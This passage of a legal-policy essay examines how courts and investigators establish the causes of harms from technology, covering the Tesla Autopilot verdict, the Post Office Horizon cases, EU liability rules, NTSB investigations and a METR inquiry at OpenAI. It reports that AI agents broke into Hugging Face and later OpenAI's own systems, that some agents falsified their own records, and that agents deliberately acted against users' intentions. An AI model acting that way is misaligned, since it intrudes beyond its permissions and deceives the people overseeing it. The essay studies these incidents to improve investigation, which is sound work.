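At 62 miles per hour, a car covers 170 feet in 1.9 seconds. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard on a dry road needs about 300 feet to stop, including about 160 feet of braking. A warning at 170 feet would have been too late for McGee to stop, though immediate automatic braking might just have been enough. But the victims' lawyers also said that other records would show the radar detecting the vehicle from more than 350 feet away. A warning at that distance could have saved Benavides if McGee had responded to it.

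Tesla (2025) argued in its motion for a new trial that McGee, the driver, would not have acted differently if the car had been designed differently. The car had given him one audible alert and four visual ones in the 75 seconds before impact, including one that it would not brake while his foot was on the accelerator. Tesla also argued that no car sold in 2019 would have avoided the crash. The victims' experts proposed three changes: blocking Autopilot on unsuitable roads, watching the driver with a camera, and braking for obstacles outside the lane. Tesla called it speculation that any of these would have changed McGee's behaviour. The effect of the first is the hardest to judge, because nobody knows whether he would have reached for his phone if he had been steering without Autopilot.

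In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. McGee had already settled, so the jury's award against Tesla looked like this:

| | Full amount | Tesla's part |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation for Benavides's death | $59 million | $19.5 million |
| Compensation for Angulo | $70 million | $23.1 million |
| Punitive damages | $200 million | $200 million |
| **Total** | **$329 million** | **About $243 million** |

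Punitive damages make up more than four fifths of what Tesla owes. According to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla*, a driver who was 67% at fault would have collected nothing in most states. The victims were bystanders, so McGee's fault reduced their compensation but did not bar it.

The missing data may have influenced the verdict more than the recovered data did. Bloom ruled that Tesla's handling of the data was irrelevant to punitive damages, but let the victims' lawyers argue that it showed "consciousness of guilt" about the defects. Tesla argues in its motion that this inflamed the jury, and quotes one of the victims' own experts telling the press that the punitive damages were due to a cover-up. The objection has some force, because losing a file in 2019 can't make a car more dangerous, and if the loss was an accident, it isn't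 evidence of what Tesla believed. But nobody knows how the jurors reasoned, and two specialists quoted by Insurance Journal thought Tesla's marketing and the design of Autopilot mattered more.

Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla, which had turned down a $60 million settlement before the trial, appealed. In July the U.S. Chamber of Commerce argued in its *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) that such verdicts discourage companies from adding safety features. Florida, Alabama and Georgia also filed a brief supporting Tesla, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. If the appeals court upholds liability but caps punitive damages at three times Tesla's share of the compensation,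 as the states suggest, the total would fall to about $170 million. The Chamber's website lists the appeal as pending.

Electrek's article also says that the trial judge sanctioned Tesla for "willful" violations in October 2025. That appears to be a mistake, and it makes the case against Tesla look stronger than it was. Electrek's *Judge sanctions Tesla for ‘willful’ and ‘deliberate’ violations in fatal crash lawsuit* had attributed that ruling to a different lawsuit, over a 2021 crash that killed Nicholas Garcia and Jazmin Alcala. In that lawsuit, according to CleanTechnica (2025), Tesla handed over 123,000 pages of test documents four days before a hearing, after claiming that it had already produced them. Tesla was negligent in one case and defiant in the other, so its conduct in one is weak evidence about its conduct in the other.

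### The Post Office and the presumption that computers work

The British Post Office cases had the opposite problem, because the courts trusted the Post Office's records too much. The records came from an accounting system called Horizon, which was not AI. When Horizon showed money missing from a branch, the Post Office blamed the subpostmaster, the self-employed person who ran the branch. According to Mayer Brown (2025), more than 900 subpostmasters were convicted of theft, fraud or false accounting between 1999 and 2015, compared with 90 in the previous eleven years. That is an increase from about 8 a year to more than 50. Such a large increase was a good reason to check the software, even though better software might have caught more thieves.

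English courts presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there was evidence to the contrary, whereas an earlier law had required proof that it was working correctly. Computer Weekly explains that the presumption followed a recommendation by the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform. To rebut it, subpostmasters needed records of faults in the Horizon software, and those records belonged to the Post Office and the software's supplier, Fujitsu. In 2019 a High Court judge found that bugs had caused shortfalls in branch accounts and that Fujitsu's staff could alter those accounts remotely. Parliament quashed the subpostmasters' convictions in 2024.

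The presumption also involves a statistical mistake. Suppose that, in a year, subpostmasters steal from 20 of 10,000 branches and the software wrongly reports shortfalls at another 20. The software is right about 99.8% of branches, but half the subpostmasters it implicates are innocent. A court sees only the 40 branches with reported shortfalls, so the software's general reliability is little help in deciding which of them had a thief. Mason (2025), in *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, adds that computer scientists don't presume that all software is reliable.

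In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for views on changing the presumption that computers work properly, in *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). It also defended the presumption in part. According to BCS, the professional body for computing, the ministry blamed the wrongful convictions on deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and warned that new checks could slow trials. But the presumption mattered too, and it made those failures worse, because a prosecutor who benefits from it has less reason to look for faults. If prosecutors had to prove that every computer was working, however, guilty people could escape conviction because nobody could certify a machine that had worked properly.

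The research project Probable Futures proposes a compromise in which courts would examine complex probabilistic systems more strictly than simple regulated devices, and prosecutors would have to show that the evidence was reliable. According to EWI's *Call for evidence Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, the ministry wants any reform to cover evidence generated by software, including AI, but not evidence that a device merely records. This distinction is hard to apply to AI agents, some of which have falsified their own records.

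Reform of the legal presumption on computer evidence has been slow. The House of Lords debated an amendment on computer evidence in February 2026, as Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26* (2026) records. One member described a postmistress, prosecuted in 1998, who had received the letter overturning her conviction only days before the debate. A minister has said work is under way to bring the issue to a "logical conclusion", according to GRIP's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence*. But the government that asked for views left office in 2026, and the ministry's page still lists no outcome, so the presumption seems to remain in force.

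### Companies that credit AI with layoffs

Companies sometimes have reason to exaggerate AI's effect rather than deny it. A company that cuts jobs because it hired too many people, or because sales are falling, may prefer to say that AI has made it more efficient. Investors like that explanation better, and AI companies welcome it.

Amazon announced about 14,000 job cuts in October 2025, in a message that called AI the most transformative technology since the internet. Two days later its chief executive, Andy Jassy, said that the cuts were "not even really AI-driven, not right now at least". New York State has asked employers since March 2025 whether automation contributed to a mass layoff. Bloomberg reported in early 2026 that none of roughly 160 companies had said yes. Those answers aren't conclusive either, because a company may have reasons to hide the role of AI on a government form,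 but somebody who reads only announcements to investors will probably overestimate AI's role in layoffs.

Studies of whole labour markets don't rely on what employers say, but in 2026 their results conflicted. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford found in August that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France reported in October that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, although total headcount had not discernibly fallen. Head Topics reported in November that Statistics Canada had found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring. Youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI.

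The Canadian result works like the negative control in a study of chatbots and self-harm. If hiring also falls where AI can hardly be the cause, something else, such as a weak economy, explains at least part of the decline. The Canadian result doesn't rule out an additional effect in exposed jobs, which the French and American figures suggest. The studies also measure different things. A company that stops recruiting beginners but keeps its existing staff can reduce youth hiring for years before its headcount changes much.

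These findings are compatible both with AI having a real effect on young people starting work and with many claims about particular layoffs being false. A worker who wants to know why she lost her job would need her employer's budgets and internal messages, and a record of who or what did her work afterwards. If the work stopped because orders fell, AI is a poor explanation for her layoff.

### Penalties for lost evidence

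Rule 37(e) governs lost electronic evidence in US federal courts, as the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida confirmed in a case against Walmart. It applies only if a party should have kept the information for a current or expected lawsuit, failed to take reasonable steps to do so, and lost something that cannot be restored or replaced. Tesla's snapshot was found, so Judge Bloom instead used the part of Rule 37 on disobeying court orders.

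The consequences depend on why the information was lost. Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot conversations disappear.

| What happened | What the court may do |
|---|---|
| The pharmacy deleted them after 30 days, before it had any reason to expect a claim | Nothing under this rule |
| It carelessly let them expire after the patient's lawyer wrote | If the loss harmed her case, no more than is needed to repair that harm |
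| It deleted them to keep them from her | Tell jurors that they may or must presume the conversations were unfavourable to the pharmacy, or even enter judgment against it |

Claimants want the presumption in the last row because it can replace the missing evidence. The plaintiffs in *Incardone v. Royal Caribbean Cruises Ltd* (2019) asked a Florida court for it after the cruise line's surveillance video was overwritten.

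Requiring intent makes sense as a matter of evidence. Someone who deletes a conversation to hide it has probably read it, so the deletion suggests that the contents were damaging. A conversation that expired automatically could have contained anything, and presuming that it was damaging could make the maker of a harmless product pay compensation. But intent is very hard to prove when the defendant also controls the records of the deletion, and claimants complain that the requirement is too lenient on careless companies. Businesses reply that without it, fear of the presumption would force them to store everything indefinitely, at great expense and some risk to privacy.

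The first row shows the biggest gap. A company that keeps no records has none to lose later, so the rule can give companies a reason to store records only briefly. Only a duty to keep records from the start, such as the logging that Ezell and colleagues recommend, would close this gap.

### The EU's presumptions of defect and cause

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, applies to products put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. It counts software, including AI systems, as a product. Liability is strict, but under Article 10 a victim must still prove a defect, damage, and a causal link between them. Articles 9 and 10 then make that easier. If the woman in the medicine case sued the pharmacy as the chatbot's manufacturer, the steps would be:

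1. She presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, for example her hospital records and a screenshot.
2. At her request, the court orders the pharmacy to disclose relevant evidence it holds. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. The pharmacy can also seek evidence from her.
3. If the pharmacy does not disclose it, the court presumes that the chatbot was defective. It also presumes this if the chatbot broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent such harm, or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the harm.
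4. Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect.
5. If technical or scientific complexity still makes proof excessively difficult for her, the court presumes the defect, the causal link or both, provided she shows that what she can't prove is at least likely.
6. The pharmacy may rebut any of these presumptions.

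If a defendant withholds evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective, but not that the defect caused the harm. This would make little difference to her, since an overdose is a typical result of advice to take too much medicine. But a court might not regard suicide as typical of any defect in a chatbot, so the family of someone who died by suicide might have to rely on the fifth step. The directive's preamble helps them somewhat, because it gives having to explain the inner workings of an AI system to prove a causal link as an example of excessive difficulty.

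How much the fifth step helps depends on what "likely" means, which the directive doesn't define. If it means more than 50%, the step adds little where that is already the standard of proof. But in German courts, for example, the judge must normally be fully convinced. If there were a 52% chance that the overdose caused her hospital stay, the woman could easily lose there without the presumption, but could win with it unless the pharmacy proved that her infection was to blame.

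A manufacturer that did not cause a harm might still have to pay for it because it can't prove that it didn't cause it. During the negotiations, industry groups objected that the rules came close to reversing the burden of proof and would expose trade secrets. BEUC, which represents European consumer organisations, wanted to reverse the burden outright. The final text is a compromise, and probably a sensible one, because a company can use good records to rebut a presumption and will struggle to do so without them.

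The directive also covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and some losses of property and data. It does not cover the loss of a job. Under its preamble, information is not a product, so a developer might argue that a wrong dose is merely information. The claimant would answer that she is suing over the software that produced it.

EU countries must also write the directive into their own law by 9 December 2026. Germany's cabinet approved a bill only in December 2025. In a country that misses the deadline, the woman could not rely on the directive directly against a private company. Judges would have to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they could, and she might have a claim against the state for the delay. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, so parties will also dispute when a chatbot that changes every few weeks was put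 on the market.

A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped with claims based on fault. The European Commission proposed it in 2022, announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and formally withdrew it that October. Under certain conditions, courts would have presumed that a company's fault caused an AI system's output. The claimant would still have had to prove that the output caused the damage. In the medicine case, a replay can test the link that courts would have presumed, but not the one she would still have had to prove.

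Many technology companies welcomed the withdrawal, saying that the proposal duplicated other rules. Consumer groups objected, with some justification, that the withdrawal left a gap. The proposal could have helped a job applicant whom hiring software had unfairly rejected, which the Product Liability Directive can't do. Such an applicant now depends on national law and on rules against discrimination, some of which shift the burden of proof to the employer.

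### A scheme in which uncertainty favours the claimant

The United States has gone much further for people who built its nuclear weapons. Under a law passed in 2000, a worker with cancer can receive $150,000 and medical care without proving that radiation probably caused it. Government scientists estimate the worker's dose from old records. A computer program then calculates the probability that radiation caused the cancer, using the formula for the excess fraction.

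The dose and the risk per unit of dose are both uncertain, so the program repeats the calculation thousands of times with different plausible values for each. The government pays if the 99th percentile of the results, the value that only 1% of them exceed, is at least 50%.

| | Best estimate | 99th percentile | Paid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker with poor dose records | 10% | 51% | Yes |
| Worker with good dose records | 30% | 44% | No |

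Only the first worker is compensated, although the second worker's cancer is three times as likely to be due to radiation. The scheme deliberately risks paying many people whose cancers had other causes. Critics call this a political decision presented as a scientific one. Workers' groups say the scheme is still too strict and too slow, since the estimates can take years and depend on incomplete records from the sites that exposed the workers. At some sites where nobody can reconstruct the doses well enough, the government skips the calculation and presumes that radiation caused a worker's cancer if it is one of 22 kinds.

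A compensation fund can more easily be generous when taxpayers pay for it. AI companies would resist paying into a similar fund, and could reasonably object that it would cover illnesses their products did not cause. The fund would also need a risk model, and nobody has one for chatbots and psychosis. With so little data, the 99th percentile might exceed 50% for almost every user who fell ill.

But under the radiation rule, uncertainty helps the claimant because it raises the 99th percentile, whereas in an ordinary lawsuit it helps the defendant, who has little reason to pay for research that might remove it. A company that had to pay claims under this rule and believed its product was safe would want good studies done quickly and would have a reason to release its data.

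## Who investigates, and on what terms

Even a company with good reason to release its data chooses what to release, so people who distrust it will want someone else to investigate. A finding is hardest to dismiss when the investigators could demand evidence, had no stake in the answer, settled their method before they knew the result, and needed nobody's permission to publish. Few investigations meet all four conditions. The victims' lawyers in the Tesla case could ask a judge to enforce their demands for evidence, but their clients had a stake in the answer. Hugging Face could publish what it liked about the break-in, but it couldn't search OpenAI's records.

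### A board that keeps lawyers out

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, probably comes closest. It investigates plane crashes and other transport accidents to find their probable cause and recommend changes. Under its rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2021), investigators can enter property, take wreckage and records, and issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to produce evidence or testify. Only the NTSB decides when and how anyone tests the evidence. In the Tesla case, the company didn't switch on the computer that held the missing data only because a hacker objected.

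The agency has about 400 employees and investigates about 2,500 accidents and incidents a year, according to the NTSB's *The Party System*. That is more than six for each employee, so it borrows experts from the organisations involved, which it calls "parties". An aircraft manufacturer might send engineers who know the engine. The rules limit what they can do:

- Nobody who holds a legal position or represents claimants or insurers may take part.
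- A party must hand over what it learns, including the results of its own internal review, and may not publish any of it without permission.
- Parties check the factual reports for errors and may propose a probable cause, but they take no part in the analysis or in writing the final report.

The NTSB can expel a party from an investigation for withholding information. An expelled company can no longer explain its product to the investigators who will write about it. This threat probably matters more than the fines, which for certain violations could reach only $1,742 in 2021. The parties' proposed findings go into a public file, so anyone can compare them with what the NTSB found.

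The U.S. Code bars anyone from using an NTSB report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. The usual argument is that engineers will speak more freely if the conclusions can't cost their employer money. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) exempts investigators' factual reports from the ban. A claimant can therefore use a factual report to show a jury how fast a car was going, but can't use the NTSB's conclusions about why it crashed.

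It is not always obvious which parts of an NTSB investigation can be used in court. Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It* describes a case in which a judge threw out an NTSB report and the parts of an expert's statement based on it. The side seeking to use the report had argued that factual information from an NTSB investigation was admissible.

Many of the people with the most at stake in an NTSB investigation are not parties to it. In *The impact of NTSB reports in civil litigation*, a lawyer writing for the pilots' association AOPA complains that pilots and their families rarely become parties, while manufacturers do. Kreindler, a law firm that represents crash victims, adds in *DC Circuit Court Rules NTSB Crash Investigation Findings Not Subject to Judicial Review* that the parties are very often potential defendants, and that nobody can appeal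 the findings to a judge. The parties don't write the conclusions, but an engineer who helps decide which component to examine can still influence them.

### The death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental self-driving system killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A human operator was in the driver's seat. Twenty months later, the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data. The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was traveling at 44 miles per hour, but never classified her as a pedestrian.

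| Seconds before impact | Classification | Prediction or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Not moving |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Not moving, or travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving, then travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the way, so the car planned to steer around it |
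| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the way, and a one-second delay before any braking began |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Alarm sounded, and the car planned to slow down gradually |

Each time the software changed its classification of the pedestrian, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it could not determine that she was walking across the road. Uber also had not designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

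Uber added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason, and it relied on the operator to react to real emergencies. But the system gave the operator no warning when the delay began. By the time the delay ended, the car could not avoid the crash within the braking limit Uber had set, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a crash less severe.

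The recorded speeds imply that the car was about 73 feet from Herzberg when the delay began. Police found that the car could brake on that road at an average of 0.92 g, harder than Uber let the system brake. At 0.92 g, it would have stopped in about 68 feet. Brakes take a moment to reach full force, so the car might still have hit her, but at much less than 39 miles per hour.

The operator told investigators that her own phone had been in her purse and that she had been using the car's display. The display's data showed that she had not touched it around that time. Police obtained records from streaming companies showing that her account had been playing a television programme for the whole trip. A camera inside the car showed her looking down for five of the last six seconds.

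Another video, from the front of the car, could have misled the investigators in the operator's favour. Herzberg appears in it only about two seconds before impact, which makes it look as if no driver could have seen her in time. Investigators who went to the road at the same time of night found visibility considerably better than in the video. An attentive operator would have had a clear view of Herzberg for at least 5.6 seconds.

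The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road and the system because her phone had distracted her. It listed several contributing factors:

- Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its operators, and lack of measures to stop them from relying too much on the automation
- Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs
- Arizona's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing

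The order of that list is open to dispute. The Volvo's own emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because both companies considered the two systems incompatible. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements and found that its braking would have avoided the crash in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo assumed that its sensors worked perfectly, and the result favoured its own product. But if the simulation was roughly right, the lack of emergency braking was a but-for cause, just as the operator's phone use was. In its findings, the NTSB criticised Uber for switching the braking off without fully replacing it, but it did not mention this in the statement of probable cause.

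Investigators who call one but-for cause "probable" and the others "contributing" are partly judging whose job it was to prevent the crash. Here, as often happens, they named the human operator's conduct as the probable cause. Uber, Volvo and Arizona's transport department were parties to the investigation. The operator and Herzberg's family were not, although the official explanation cites both the operator's conduct and Herzberg's.

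Although Uber and Arizona were parties to the investigation, the NTSB's report was not favourable to either. Uber supplied most of the data, but investigators compared it with records from Volvo's separate control units and found the two consistent. Anyone who disagrees with the NTSB's ranking of the causes can use its timeline to argue for a different ranking.

### A panel that sided with the defendants

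In the 1990s, thousands of American women sued the makers of silicone breast implants, claiming the implants had caused lupus, rheumatoid arthritis and other illnesses. According to California Healthline's *BREAST IMPLANTS*, Baxter, Bristol-Myers Squibb and 3M settled for almost $4 billion in total. Dow Corning, the largest maker, agreed to pay another $3.2 billion.

Judge Sam Pointer, who oversaw the federal silicone implant cases, appointed four experts in toxicology, rheumatology, epidemiology and immunology to review the evidence. In December 1998, after two years' work, they reported that the evidence so far did not show that the implants caused disease, according to California Healthline's *SILICONE IMPLANTS*. Pointer had also asked them to testify on video so that other federal courts could use their testimony.

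American judges rarely appoint neutral panels of scientific experts. The Federal Judicial Center's *Neutral Science Panels*, by Hooper, Cecil and Willging (2001), calls such panels a marked departure from the tradition of each side hiring its own experts. The study includes a questionnaire for screening candidates for conflicts of interest and bias.

The panel's conclusion was also hard to dismiss because two other groups, working separately, reached closely matching findings, according to California Healthline. One was a group of scientific advisers appointed by a judge in Oregon. The other was the Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government and reviewed more than a thousand studies. By then the companies had already promised billions of dollars in settlements, which is another reason not to treat a settlement as evidence of cause.

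A researcher aligned with the women told CBS News that the report really meant "We don't know". She was right that a lack of evidence for harm does not prove safety. But a strong effect becomes unlikely when several large studies test for one and don't find it.

The panel's scope was a more serious limitation. It considered diseases affecting the whole body and left out local problems, such as ruptured implants. In 2011 the US Food and Drug Administration reported a possible link between implants and a rare cancer of the immune system, and the agency now accepts that link. The panel's finding on lupus and arthritis can still be correct, but it did not show that implants were harmless.

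A judge could appoint a similar panel on chatbots and psychosis, but it would have much less to review. The implant panel worked from published studies and didn't have to collect its own data. Nobody has yet measured the risk ratio for chatbots and psychosis, so a panel that started today would probably have to answer that it doesn't know.

### Six days at OpenAI

The METR and Redwood Research staff who examined the Hugging Face break-in worked on very different terms from the NTSB's. Wijk and colleagues describe those terms in detail.

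| | NTSB | Investigators at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Can demand it | Could ask for it |
| Scope | NTSB decides | Seven agreed questions, and dates that OpenAI set |
| Time | Twenty months for Tempe | Six days on site |
| Funding | US government | No payment, but about $400,000 of free use of OpenAI's models |
| Company's role in the report | Checks facts and proposes findings | Commented on drafts, including their emphasis and tone |
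| Confidential information | NTSB can publish it if a finding depends on it | OpenAI could remove anything that was not public |

OpenAI gave the investigators more access than it had promised. It had planned a two-day visit but invited them back twice after they raised questions about the data. They spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers.

The investigators also negotiated the right to describe the terms of their access and to state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything important without an agreed explanation. They wrote that, except where the report noted it, nothing OpenAI removed was important to their conclusions. Readers can't check this, but they know the investigators were free to say otherwise. OpenAI allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning in the public report, although the private version had more than 100.

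The limits on scope matter more. The agreed period ended on 13 July, so it excluded the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. The investigators also agreed not to assess whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the agents had penetrated Hugging Face, or whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs were adequate. A court would need answers to such questions to decide whether OpenAI had been careless, so nobody can fairly cite the report as clearing the company. OpenAI did ask the investigators to examine one additional question, whether the test itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour. This was a reasonable question, though the answer might make the model look better.

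In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues write that METR depends on good relationships with AI companies. They knew their work might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and say this affected "judgment calls" during drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. The admission is to their credit, since many hired experts have a similar incentive and don't mention it. But this dependence, more than the free credits, is the main weakness of the arrangement. Unlike the NTSB, METR needs a company's invitation to investigate, which gives it a reason to be polite.

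METR had asked for much more just before the visit. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants AI companies to keep systematic records of such incidents and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or reviewing the work. It had already documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

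It describes researchers who could run every model involved, see complete transcripts or the original environments, interview staff, and search the training data for similar behaviour. At OpenAI, the researchers could interview staff and see most of the transcripts, but they could not run the main model, and how training had produced the behaviour was out of scope.

METR also suggests removing parts of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changes. This applies the logic of a replay to training, and could show why a model was inclined to cheat, not just what it did. But retraining a large model for every suspected cause would be extremely expensive, so investigators would probably have to use smaller models. The company could then dispute whether the results applied to the original.

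### Proposals for an AI investigator

After the break-in, some Americans wanted an inquiry that didn't depend on OpenAI's consent. *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents* (Toh, 2026) called on Congress to examine the systemic failures behind such incidents to inform regulation. A Senate subcommittee held a hearing on 30 September. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reported that the subcommittee's chairman, Josh Hawley, said OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined to appear.

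Congress can compel witnesses, but it is a poor judge of technical causes because its members often already have a policy to defend. Hawley argued at the hearing that developers should pay for the damage their systems cause. Making developers liable would give victims a clearer right to sue, but they would still need somebody to establish what the system had done.

Others have proposed a permanent body. In 2017 the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman called for a "National Algorithms Safety Board" modelled on the NTSB. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for inspectors who investigate incidents involving self-driving vehicles without assigning blame, but they would have no role in a death blamed on a chatbot.

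The United States briefly had something similar for computer security. President Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2021. It had no subpoena power, and some of its members worked for technology companies, but in 2024 it concluded that Microsoft could have prevented a Chinese intrusion into US officials' email. In January 2025 the new administration dismissed its members while they were examining another intrusion. An AI board would be harder to abolish if Congress created it.

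Such a board would face at least four objections.

Companies fear that an investigation would expose trade secrets about how they build their models. The NTSB has a workable rule for this. It can publish confidential business information when a key finding, a safety recommendation or its statement of probable cause depends on it, but it must give the company at least ten days' notice. Someone investigating an AI system could also examine the model on the company's premises, as the METR team did with the transcripts, so that no copy left the building.

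**Privacy.** The NTSB can subpoena medical records and personal phones, but a crash usually involves a limited number of people. Comparing Adam Raine's conversations with other users' would involve thousands of people who never agreed to it. Software could sort those conversations without showing them to anyone, but someone would still have to read a sample to check the sorting. The law would need to specify who may read the conversations and when they must delete their copies.

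The people who best understand a frontier model mostly work for the company that made it. The NTSB handles the same problem by borrowing engineers from the companies involved but doing the analysis itself. It can do this because its own specialists can tell when an engineer's explanation doesn't make sense. An AI board would have to compete with AI companies to hire such specialists. It would also need its own computers and models. Otherwise it would have to rely on the accused company's model to read the evidence, as the METR team had to.

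A company will be less candid with investigators if it expects its answers to appear in a lawsuit, and it will ask its lawyers to write them. For AI investigations, Congress could copy the ban on using National Transportation Safety Board reports in claims for damages. A family like the Raines could then use the investigators' reconstruction of the conversations in court, but not their opinion on what caused the death. A company that the investigators had cleared could not cite their opinion either.

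But the ban covers only claims for damages. The day before the Senate hearing, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI over the break-in. Liu reports that the group wants a court order to keep OpenAI and its agents out of other people's computers without permission, and is not asking for money. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". A ban copied word for word from the NTSB's law would not apply to a case like this, so a cautious lawyer might still advise the company to say as little as possible.
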